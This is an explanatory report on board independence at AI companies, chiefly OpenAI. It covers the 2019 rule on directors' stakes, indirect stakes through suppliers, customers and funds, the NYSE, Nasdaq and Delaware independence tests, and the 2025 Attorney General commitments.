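# Board independence at AI companies and the rule against indirect financial stakes

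## Boards, independence and the promises AI companies made

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. Some directors may also run the business as executives, while others come from outside. A company calls an outside director independent when that person is not an employee or manager and is judged to have no tie that could sway their decisions. Investors, courts and regulators count on independent directors to check the executives.

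Board independence has become contested at companies that develop advanced AI because some of them have promised to put a public mission ahead of profit. A director who profits when the company grows has a personal reason to interpret that promise loosely. The most obvious conflict comes from a direct stake, meaning shares, options or profit rights in the AI company itself. An indirect stake is a financial interest in someone or something else, such as a supplier, a customer, an investment fund or a spouse's business, whose value depends on the AI company's decisions. The best documented case is OpenAI, which published a rule about its directors' stakes in 2019.

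### What directors do, and for whom

OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's board, rather than its shareholders, manages its business or directs those who do. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text on the statute, calls the board's power over management plenary.

Most outside directors have other jobs, so they leave the daily work to executives and keep the largest decisions for themselves. They choose the chief executive and can dismiss that person. They also approve mergers, major financings and similar commitments, and monitor risks that could ruin the company or hurt other people. A board can delegate a subject to a committee, which is a small group of its own members. Open Casebook notes that Delaware law allows a board to delegate almost all of its authority this way.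 Three or four people may then decide a question for the whole company, so their personal interests matter more than those of directors who never vote on it.

Directors hold this power for the benefit of others, which makes them fiduciaries in law. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, names two duties that follow. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts generally do not second-guess directors who have met both duties, even when a decision turns out badly.

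Whose interests directors must serve depends on the kind of company. The law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. In 2013, Delaware created an alternative, the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors*, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. In its first decision on PBCs, issued in 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that their directors' duties cannot be simply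 to get stockholders the best value, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

The public has little means of enforcing that balance. Under § 365, a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, pointed out in *An Open Letter* (2025) that this leaves only shareholders able to sue over the balance, and they have strong financial reasons to favor returns. Litigation therefore pushes a PBC's directors toward returns, and the directors' own freedom from financial interest is one of the few things that could push them toward the public benefit.

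The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents those beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes them in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity".

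### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call a director independent may mean that the director has no job at the company, has nothing to gain or lose from a particular decision, or can stand up to the chief executive. A director can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

Employment is the easiest tie to check, since a person is either on the payroll or not, but it also reveals the least. For example, a retired executive who owns a tenth of a company's main supplier has a large financial stake in the company's purchases without being its employee.

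A director's conflicts of interest have to be judged vote by vote. A director who owns part of a supplier has a conflict when the board picks a supplier, but perhaps none when it picks an auditor. An employee on the board may also have nothing at stake in a given vote. The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal, which means staying out of the decision. Recusal works for occasional conflicts, but it works badly for a director whose outside holdings rise and fall with nearly everything the company does, because that director would have to sit out most decisions.

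Influence is harder to see than a job or a financial stake. A director with neither may still defer to a chief executive who is an old friend, who proposed them for the seat, or who decides what they read. People outside the boardroom can also influence a board's decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, but he soon returned to both posts. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) attributes his return to a wave of support that included virtually all of the company's employees. A *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes it to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. The chapter treats the episode as a sign that the company may have drifted from its first commitments. Petitioners who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring argued that the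 staff were protecting their own financial stakes, which OpenAI called an outrageous claim with "zero support". On any of these accounts, the directors had full legal power over the chief executive but could not make their decision last.

A review that Not For Private Gain (2026) published in September shows how much a board's independence can depend on the definition used. The review notes that Altman is the only OpenAI director who is an employee or manager, so a large majority of the board is independent under a definition that considers only employment. But it judges that most of the directors are entangled with OpenAI's business, for instance because they run companies that are significant customers. That judgment comes from the company's critics, and a business tie does not prove that a director's vote has changed. Still, counting employees cannot refute the judgment, because it concerns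 the directors' interests.

### Why a public mission raises the stakes

Investors in an ordinary company often like directors to own shares, because a director who gains and loses with them will look after their money. At a company that has promised to put its mission first, owning shares works against that promise, at least when the mission conflicts with profit. Suppose a director holds shares worth $10 million and expects a three-month delay of a new product to cut the share price by 3 percent. Voting for the delay would cost the director $300,000, while the benefit, a lower chance of harm, would go almost entirely to other people.

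Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. In 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In the passage quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony shows that the committee uses its power to seek delays, but not how much money was ever at issue, because OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened.

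In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If the board kept this promise, it might wipe out much of the value of every stake in the company, including any that its members held.

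In October 2025, the Attorneys General of California and Delaware made the priority of the mission a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, through a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. When directors of the for-profit company decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty of directors at a public benefit corporation. The practical case for adding a rule on financial stakes is that regulators can inspect a director's holdings but not a director's motives. Anthropic addressed the same problem through the appointment process, by giving a separate body of trustees the power to elect directors.

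### The 2019 rule

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $130 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than donors would give. On 11 March that year, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake.

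The announcement then set two limits on the board. The first was that only a minority of directors could hold "financial stakes in the partnership" at one time. The board had eight members that month, so at most three could hold stakes. Three directors (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) were employees, and OpenAI LP intended to offer employees equity, but the announcement did not list who held any.

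The second limit was on voting. When the interests of the limited partners (the investors and employees) might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, "only board members without such stakes can vote". OpenAI's one example was decisions about payouts to investors and employees. The rule was strong because a possible conflict was enough to trigger it, and directors with a stake then lost their vote automatically, whether or not their colleagues thought the stake had affected anyone's judgment. One weakness was that the announcement did not say who would decide which votes the rule covered.

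The rule covered only stakes "in the partnership", meaning OpenAI LP, and "such stakes" in the sentence on voting referred to the same stakes. A director with a large investment in a company that sold computing power to OpenAI would have counted as having no stake, as would a director whose own firm built its products on OpenAI's models. This rule would have let both vote on anything, including a contract with their own company. Directors still owed a general duty of loyalty, and the Charter contained a broader pledge to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, but the pledge set no test for a conflict and did not take away anyone's vote.

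The announcement also did not explain what counted as holding a stake. It listed Reid Hoffman, an investor, among the directors who were not employees, and his charitable foundation among the investors in OpenAI LP. The foundation's money was not Hoffman's own, and any return would have gone to charity, but the board might still have had to vote on payouts to an investor connected to one of its directors. A reader cannot tell from the rule whether it permitted this connection.

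The narrow wording probably looked adequate at the time. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees and intended to concentrate on research, "not commercial products", so few outside companies depended on its decisions. The gap widened as OpenAI took on large suppliers and corporate customers while its public statements kept the same narrow scope. In his 2023 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman listed among the safeguards in OpenAI's structure a majority-independent board whose independent directors "do not hold equity in OpenAI", as quoted in *Not For Private Gain*. This safeguard, too, covered only shares in OpenAI.

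A public benefit corporation (PBC) replaced the partnership's successor in October 2025. Delaware law does not require a PBC to have a majority of independent directors, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI's original plan did not mention one. The Attorneys General obtained a commitment to an independent majority. Their test of independence covers any relationship or interest that could compromise a director's judgment, not only equity, but the company's own board decides who meets it. The California memorandum calls for robust conflict-of-interest policies rather than the automatic loss of a vote. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy when Not For Private Gain reviewed the matter in September 2026.

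### OpenAI's structure today

The OpenAI Foundation is the original nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, formed in October 2025, is the PBC that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group's shares, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and can halt the release of a model. The Foundation has eleven directors, Altman and ten people whom OpenAI calls independent. Nine of the eleven, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board, so most of the people who oversee the company for the nonprofit also direct it. The other two, Kolter and the AI safety researcher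 Paul Christiano, attend the Group's board as non-voting observers. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment together with a seat on the Safety and Security Committee.

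## How a director without shares can still profit

A director can obey a rule like OpenAI's 2019 rule and still gain or lose millions of dollars through the board's decisions, because an AI company's purchases and products change what many other businesses are worth.

### Where the money comes from

The simplest case is a director who owns or runs a supplier. AI companies buy large amounts of chips, computing power and electricity, so a supplier's owner gains when the board picks that supplier, signs a longer contract or accepts a higher price. Safety decisions can also affect a supplier's sales, since a company that postpones training a model may need fewer chips that year. A contract can make the supplier's owners richer before the AI company pays anything. In April 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article republished by Mint, that OpenAI had refused to invest in Helion,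 a nuclear fusion startup in which Altman is a major investor, but had agreed a deal for the right to buy Helion's electricity. Helion then cited the contract to investors while raising money at a price that would increase the value of existing stakes.

A director may instead run a business that buys from the AI company, such as a software firm that builds on its models. That firm benefits from low prices, early access to new models and any assurance that the AI company will not launch a competing product. Low prices hurt the AI company's shareholders, so the director's interests conflict with theirs on pricing. Their interests may well align on safety, because both can lose money if the board withholds a model that customers are waiting for.

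An investment fund can give a director an indirect stake in an asset. Suppose a director is a partner in a fund that finances data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run. The fund does well if a tenant signs a long lease and keeps paying. If the AI company abandons a planned expansion, the fund may have an expensive building and no tenant. Partners usually receive a share of the fund's profits on top of the return on their own money. A partner entitled to 2 percent of the profits would lose $10 million if a canceled lease reduced them by $500 million. This partner owns no shares in the AI company and formally owns no part of the data center. Only look-through reveals the stake, by treating each partner as the owner of a proportionate share of the fund's holdings.

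Shares in a rival have the opposite effect. A director who owns them gains when the AI company delays a release, loses important staff or gives away its research, and so might vote for caution for the wrong reason. The stop-and-assist promise in OpenAI's Charter creates an unusual version of this problem, because a director with shares in the project that OpenAI would assist could make a lot of money by voting to keep the promise.

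Any of these holdings may belong to a director's spouse or to a family office, a private firm that manages one family's wealth. The same decisions affect their value, but a rule that covers only what the director owns will not apply to them. For example, Mint reports that Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through what is now the couple's family office.

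Borrowing against shares makes a director more vulnerable to a fall in their price. A director with supplier shares worth $100 million might borrow $40 million against them, from a lender who can demand repayment if the shares fall below $80 million. A 20 percent fall costs the director $20 million with or without the loan, but with the loan that is a third of the $60 million left after subtracting the debt. Any further fall could force the director to sell while the price is low. The director therefore has a reason to oppose anything that might cause a sudden drop, even if the shares would later recover. Such loans are a practical concern at OpenAI, since Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line that he uses to make other investments.

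A director without shares may hope that a supplier will invest in their next company, or that a powerful investor will recommend them for another board. Almost any decision that pleases that supplier or investor could then benefit the director, and a list of the director's assets would not reveal this. Sitting on the boards of both a buyer and a seller can also create a conflict, even without shares, because the director owes loyalty to each.

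### Estimating a director's exposure

For a director who owns part of an outside firm, a simple multiplication gives a rough idea of how much money a decision puts at stake:

Exposure = the director's share of the firm × the firm's value × the part of that value that depends on the AI company × the change that the decision would cause in that part

In a hypothetical case, an AI company's board is voting on whether to delay a new model. Director A owns a tiny stake in the company, while Director B owns none of it but holds 5 percent of a supplier.

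| | Director A | Director B |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | 0.001% of the AI company | 5% of a supplier |
| Value of the firm | $850 billion | $20 billion |
| Value of the holding | $8.5 million | $1 billion |
| Part that depends on the AI company | 100% | 30% |
| Fall in that part caused by the delay | 5% | 10% |
| Director's loss | $425,000 | $30 million |

A ban on direct stakes would cover only Director A, although Director B has about 70 times as much to lose. If only 3 percent of the supplier's value depended on the AI company, rather than 30 percent, Director B would still lose $3 million, about seven times as much as Director A. Their losses would be equal at about 0.4 percent.

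An indirect stake can also distort decisions that a direct stake would improve. Suppose the AI company overpays the supplier by $100 million. Ignoring taxes, Director A loses about $1,000 as a shareholder, while Director B gains about $5 million. Director B therefore has a much stronger incentive to approve the overpayment than Director A has to object to it.

Listed companies usually guard against this by paying their top executives partly in shares and barring them from large outside stakes, according to Mint's article. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is in nearly the reverse position. He took no direct equity, and NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* (2026) notes that most of his wealth comes from investments outside the company. He has since called his decision to forgo equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". A company that bans direct stakes but allows indirect ones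 may end up with directors whose only financial interests are in its suppliers and customers.

The formula is only as accurate as its estimates. Outsiders rarely know how much of a private supplier's value depends on one customer, and even the directors can only guess how much a delay would change that value. The formula also leaves out the director's total wealth, though losing $30 million would matter less to a billionaire than to a retired professor. It can't be applied to a job the director hopes to get, because the job has no market value to multiply.

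### Why an independent majority can fail

If one director out of nine would profit from a bad decision, the other eight can outvote that person. This protection can fail even if nobody pays a bribe.

It works poorly when several directors would profit from the same decision. People with long careers in technology often invest in the same companies, so their interests may rise and fall together. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page by critics of the company, OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another board member all held personal equity in Cerebras, a chip supplier to which OpenAI gave a $20 billion contract. Directors can also share an interest through different firms. One might own shares in a chip maker, another might be a partner in a data-center fund, and a third might run a large customer. All three could lose money if the AI company stopped releasing models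 for a year.

Directors also tend to defer to whichever colleague knows the subject best. On a contract for chips, that may be someone who made money investing in chips. The others might follow this person's advice in good faith and, with no stake of their own, vote the same way as a board full of chip investors. A director may also hesitate to challenge a colleague whose support they will need next month.

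Recusal removes a conflicted director from the vote, but it leaves fewer people to decide. If four of nine directors step aside, three of the remaining five can decide the matter. The problem is worse on a committee. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, points out that the Safety and Security Committee, which could block releases worth tens of billions of dollars, then had four members. Two recusals would have left those decisions to two people.

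A person who steps aside from a decision may still influence it. Mint's article reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion, even though he was recused from company decisions about it. Some employees avoided an internal chat about the proposal because they worried their comments might end up in court. OpenAI turned the investment down, which suggests that its staff and other leaders were able to resist, but they still had to judge a request from their chief executive that could make him richer.

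### Friends of the chief executive

Directors can also go easy on a chief executive because they like that person. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for this effect at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They focused on directors who passed the conventional test of independence, which ruled out current and former employees, relatives of executives, customers, suppliers and people with certain other business ties.

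Hwang and Kim then checked what each director had in common with the chief executive. They counted military service, attendance at the same university at around the same age, birth in the same region or foreign country, the same academic subject, the same industry, and a close connection to the same third director. They classified a director with two or more of these links as "socially dependent".

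By the conventional test, 87 percent of the boards had an independent majority. When Hwang and Kim required directors to pass the social test as well, the figure fell to 62 percent. At Cardinal Health, a healthcare company, ten of the 13 directors in 2000 were independent by the conventional test, but only five passed both tests. One of the directors who failed the social test came from the chief executive's hometown, had graduated from the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

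Boards with these ties were more generous to the chief executive. After accounting for differences such as company size and performance, Hwang and Kim found that boards with a majority independent by both tests paid the chief executive about $3.3 million a year less than other boards. Average pay was $12.8 million. Independence by the conventional test alone made no significant difference to total pay. Boards that passed both tests also linked pay more closely to results. When shareholders lost 20 percent, these boards cut the chief executive's pay by about 18 percent on average, roughly ten percentage points more than boards that passed only the conventional test.

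Hwang and Kim found that companies where social ties were associated with higher chief executive pay went on to perform slightly worse. A complicated business might need both a highly paid chief executive and directors who get along well enough to give useful advice. That could explain some of the link between ties and pay, but weak supervision better fits the worse performance. Hwang and Kim also followed boards after 81 appointments of new chief executives. The average share of socially dependent directors fell from 27 to 25 percent when the new chief executive arrived, then rose to 28 percent by the third year. Chief executives may have been helping to choose directors who resembled them.

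The study cannot prove that friendship caused the higher pay. Two people who were born in the Midwest and studied economics may never have met, and Hwang and Kim did not ask directors who their friends were. Their evidence also comes from large listed companies two decades ago, and it concerns pay and dismissal, not product safety. The study does show that a test based on jobs, family and business ties can miss relationships associated with weaker supervision. A director who finds it awkward to cut a friend's bonus might also find it awkward to delay that friend's biggest product launch.

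### The OpenAI Foundation's own stake

The organization that supervises a company can have its own financial interest in it, as the OpenAI Foundation does through its 26 percent stake in OpenAI Group. If the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had halted a model just after the restructuring and the Group's value had fallen by 5 percent, the Foundation's $130 billion stake would have lost $6.5 billion on paper. None of that money belonged to the directors personally, but they are responsible for the Foundation's charitable work, and the loss would have left less money for grants.

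OpenAI presents this link as an advantage. Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds and will pay for philanthropy. The Foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks. The case for the stake is strongest if these grants do a lot of good and the company can grow safely. The stake also makes the Foundation's plans depend on the share price, because much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares rather than cash, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes.

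The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contract that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation's initial stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so if no new shares were issued, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion to meet that target. By early November 2026, investors were valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Part of that increase came from money that new investors had put in, so each share was worth less than two and a half times its initial value. OpenAI has said that the warrant could bring "significant additional equity", but it has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get.

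Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant will encourage the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better, and that this could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. According to OpenAI, the number of extra shares depends on how far the share price exceeds the target when the warrant expires after 15 years. On those terms, reaching the target early earns nothing by itself, although the coalition's description of the target as a tenfold increase within 15 years might suggest a race to reach it. Delaying a release by six months in 2027 would reduce the payout only if the delay still held down the share price in 2040.

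That reduces the worry about speed but doesn't remove it. A company that falls behind a competitor may never catch up, so a short delay could affect the share price many years later. The warrant also rewards gambling, because it pays nothing below the target and pays more the further the price rises above it. Suppose a cautious plan would multiply the share price by eight, while a risky plan has an even chance of multiplying it by 14 or leaving it unchanged. The cautious plan is better for ordinary shareholders, since the risky one would multiply the price by only 7.5 on average. But only the risky plan could trigger the warrant, and if the warrant were large enough, the Foundation would make more money on average by taking the risk.

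Even before the restructuring, the Foundation had a reason to want extreme success, because it would have received any profits above the investors' caps. Press reports put its ordinary equity at only about 2 percent then. The 26 percent stake may therefore be the bigger change, because it loses value whenever the share price falls, even if a tenfold increase was never likely. Critics face a dilemma, because Not For Private Gain also called for the Foundation to receive full value for the profits it gave up, but every additional share increases the Foundation's interest in the company's growth. According to 80,000 Hours, the Attorneys General hired their own financial advisers to confirm that the deal was fair to the nonprofit, but a fair price does not show how the stake will affect decisions about safety.

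The 2025 agreements partly address the problem by requiring directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Because the Foundation is itself a stockholder, this rule appears to bar directors from protecting the value of its shares in those decisions. But a director might sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more for humanity, and count that as part of the mission.

The stake could influence the Foundation's grants too. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation might avoid funding research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's models, since the findings could cost the company money. It might also try to help people who lose their jobs to AI by paying for courses that teach them to use ChatGPT, which would bring OpenAI more customers.

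## Who decides that a director is independent

A company's board usually decides which of its members are independent. Stock exchanges limit the board's discretion, and a judge may review its decision if someone sues. The tests for independence use different criteria, so a director can pass one and fail another. Director B, the hypothetical director who owns 5 percent of a supplier, could pass most of them.

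### The stock exchange tests

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require the companies they list to have a majority of independent directors. OpenAI Group is not listed yet, so neither exchange's rules apply to it.

Under Section 303A.02 of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual, a director counts as independent only if the board finds that the director has no material relationship with the company, including as a partner, shareholder or officer of another organization. "Material" has no fixed meaning. The NYSE's commentary lists commercial, banking, legal, charitable and family ties among the possible material relationships, and the board decides whether a particular tie is material.

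Some ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks. A director is not independent if, in the past three years, they worked for the company or a close relative was one of its executives. The same applies if they or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of that period, not counting directors' fees, certain pension payments and a relative's pay for a job below executive level. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 has the same three-year period and $120,000 limit, with slightly different exceptions. For other relationships, boards of Nasdaq-listed companies consider whether the relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment.

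The exchanges differ more over payments between the listed company and a firm the director has ties to. The NYSE disqualifies a director who works for a firm that paid the listed company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2 percent of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the past three years. Nasdaq disqualifies a partner, controlling shareholder or executive of the other firm if the payments exceed $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater.

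Measuring payments against the recipient's revenue matters a lot when the AI company is the seller. Suppose a director runs a software firm with annual revenue of $1 billion, and the firm pays OpenAI $60 million a year. The NYSE's limit would be $20 million, so the director would not count as independent. Nasdaq's limit would depend on OpenAI's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. At that rate the limit would be $2.5 billion, and the director would count as independent unless the board objected on other grounds.

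Director B would pass both numerical tests however much the AI company paid the supplier, because B neither works for the supplier nor controls it. A partner in a data-center fund might also pass if the AI company paid its rent to a separate company that owned the building. Owning shares in a rival would not trigger the limits, since the two companies may never pay each other. In each case, only the board's general judgment could disqualify the director.

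Neither exchange disqualifies a director merely for owning the listed company's shares. According to its commentary, the NYSE is concerned with independence from management, and a large shareholder has good reason to supervise executives closely. OpenAI's 2019 rule addressed a different danger, that directors would put their own returns ahead of the mission. A director with $100 million of OpenAI shares could therefore pass an exchange's test while holding the kind of stake that the 2019 rule covered.

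### The exemption for controlled companies

Both exchanges exempt a company from needing a majority of independent directors if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. These controlled companies also don't need fully independent committees for pay and nominations, but they still need an independent audit committee to oversee their accounts. Federal securities rules bar audit committee members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company, including some fees paid through a spouse or a firm.

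Founders can use the exemption to keep control after selling shares to the public. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, but that an independent trust can appoint most of its directors. Because the exemption depends on votes for directors, the founders' 50.1 percent does not settle whether Anthropic qualifies.

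OpenAI Group might qualify for the exemption because the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint its directors. If the Group listed its shares and used the exemption, the exchange would not require an independent majority. The 2025 agreements would still require one, and their definition of independence would matter more because the majority would not also have to meet an exchange's test.

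### How Delaware judges assess independence

Delaware judges usually assess a director's independence for a particular decision. They examine whether the director has a personal interest in the decision, or a tie to someone who does, that could sway the director's judgment.

*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) shows how far that inquiry can go. Shareholders of Oracle accused its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares while they knew of bad news that the public did not. Oracle formed a committee of two new directors, both professors at Stanford University, to investigate, and the committee recommended ending the case. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught a member of the committee. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and discussed giving more.

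No one showed that either professor would lose his job or any money by recommending a lawsuit, but Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused to end the case because the committee had not proved that it was independent. He reasoned that people also act out of friendship, gratitude and loyalty to institutions, and that accusing a colleague or benefactor of insider trading would be unusually hard. A list of the professors' investments would not have revealed these ties.

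The result depended partly on who had the burden of proof. A committee that wants to end a shareholders' lawsuit must prove its own independence, but in most other disputes the shareholders must show that a director is not independent. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that sharing Martha Stewart's social circles, or even being her friend, was not enough to cast doubt on the independence of her company's directors at the start of a case.

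Judges also consider a board's own findings. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), shareholders sued over share sales by insiders at Zynga, a games company. Two directors were partners in a venture capital firm that owned about 9 percent of Zynga and had invested in a business co-founded by the wife of Zynga's controlling shareholder. Zynga's board had declined to classify the two as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The Delaware Supreme Court gave that decision considerable weight and allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

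### The 2025 presumption

In March 2025, Delaware made a board's favorable findings harder to challenge by passing Senate Bill 21. The bill amended section 144 of the state's corporation statute, which covers transactions in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have an interest. If enough properly informed, disinterested directors approve such a transaction in good faith, their approval can protect the people involved from damages and court orders.

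The amendments also changed how a judge decides who is disinterested. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the exchange's test, the law presumes that the director is disinterested, unless the director is a party to the transaction. When the transaction involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the test to the director's ties with that shareholder. To overcome the presumption, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest, or a material relationship with someone who does.

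Suppose a listed AI company buys chips from a supplier in which Director B has a $1 billion holding. If the board has certified B as independent, the presumption still applies, because B is not a party to the contract. A shareholder who could prove the size of the holding would have a strong argument against the presumption, but one who had only heard that B invested in chip companies would probably fail.

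SB 21 also limited the company records that shareholders can inspect, but those records still include the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence. A shareholder with a proper purpose might discover an indirect stake by reading them. The public has no right to see the questionnaires, even if the company's stated mission is to benefit humanity.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in early 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. A shareholder had argued that the amendments unlawfully took power from the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and could not apply to transactions made before they passed. The justices rejected both arguments. They did not decide how much evidence is needed to overcome the presumption, so it is not yet clear how a judge would treat a director with a large indirect stake. Because the amendments concern transactions with interested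 parties, they may not change the approach in *Oracle* for committees that investigate lawsuits.

### California's limit for charities

The rule in section 5227 of the California Corporations Code is much simpler. At most 49 percent of a charity's directors may be "interested persons", meaning people whom the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months and their close relatives. Reasonable fees for serving as a director don't count. On a board of eleven, the limit is five.

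California's limit almost certainly does not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit. It covers public benefit nonprofits formed under California law, and American courts generally apply the law of a corporation's home state to the makeup of its board. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware in 2015, as the Delaware Department of Justice confirms, and Delaware's corporation statute has no equivalent limit. In its memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) relied instead on the state's power to supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

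Even if Section 5227 applied, it would reveal little about OpenAI's directors, because it counts payments from the charity to the director. A director whose company sells software to OpenAI Group, or who owns shares in one of the Group's suppliers, would not become an interested person for that reason.

### What OpenAI promised in 2025

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum sets the independence test that now binds OpenAI, and Delaware's statement contains a matching commitment. A majority of OpenAI Group's board must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or members of management, and the PBC Board must determine that they have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment".

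Paragraph 15 is stricter than the exchanges' rules in one respect. It covers any interest, including a stake in a supplier, customer or rival, and the word "could" means that a possibility of influence is enough. Boards of Nasdaq-listed companies need only exclude relationships that they believe would interfere with independent judgment. On a natural reading of the paragraph, Director B should not count as independent, because a possible $30 million loss could sway almost anyone.

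But the paragraph has none of the exchanges' fixed limits. It sets no maximum for payments between companies and no waiting period for former employees, and it does not mention relatives. A person who left OpenAI's management last month could qualify today if the board found that the old job could not affect their judgment. The paragraph does not stop directors from voting on their own status, or the chief executive from voting on the status of the people who supervise him. The board also doesn't have to publish its reasons.

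Paragraph 15, the memorandum's main guarantee of independence, applies only to the for-profit company's board. The Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a model, belongs to the Foundation's board, so its members do not have to pass this test. A separate provision does keep the committee's chair off the for-profit board.

Paragraph 16 requires OpenAI to have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't define "robust". OpenAI Group must also have committees of only independent directors for audit and risk, executive pay, and nominations and governance. If the board wrongly certifies someone as independent under paragraph 15, that person can also join these committees and help set the chief executive's pay or choose candidates for the board.

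| Test | Who applies it | Owner of 5% of a supplier | Chief executive of a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | The board, within fixed limits | Left to the board | Fails if yearly payments exceed $1 million or 2% of the customer's revenue, whichever is greater |
| Nasdaq | The board, within fixed limits | Left to the board | Fails if yearly payments exceed $200,000 or 5% of the AI company's revenue, whichever is greater |
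| Delaware case law | A judge, if someone sues | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision |
| Section 144 since 2025 | A judge, starting from a listed company's own finding | Presumed disinterested if certified | Presumed disinterested if certified and not personally a party |
| Section 5227 | California charities; courts can correct violations | Not counted | Not counted |
| Paragraph 15 | OpenAI Group's board | Left to the board | Left to the board |

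### Boards that certify their own members

When the restructuring closed, whether OpenAI had kept its promise of an independent majority depended on the board's own judgment of three directors. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter about AI, counted four of the for-profit board's eight members as plausibly not independent: Altman, an employee, and three outside directors who ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial activity. If none of the four was independent, the board was one independent director short of a majority. The board considered the three outside directors independent, and the Attorneys General apparently accepted its view.

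The board has since grown to nine, so it needs five independent directors, and Altman cannot be one of them. The board could wrongly count three of the other eight as independent and still have its majority, but a fourth mistake would leave it one short. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15 in September because of the directors' business ties.

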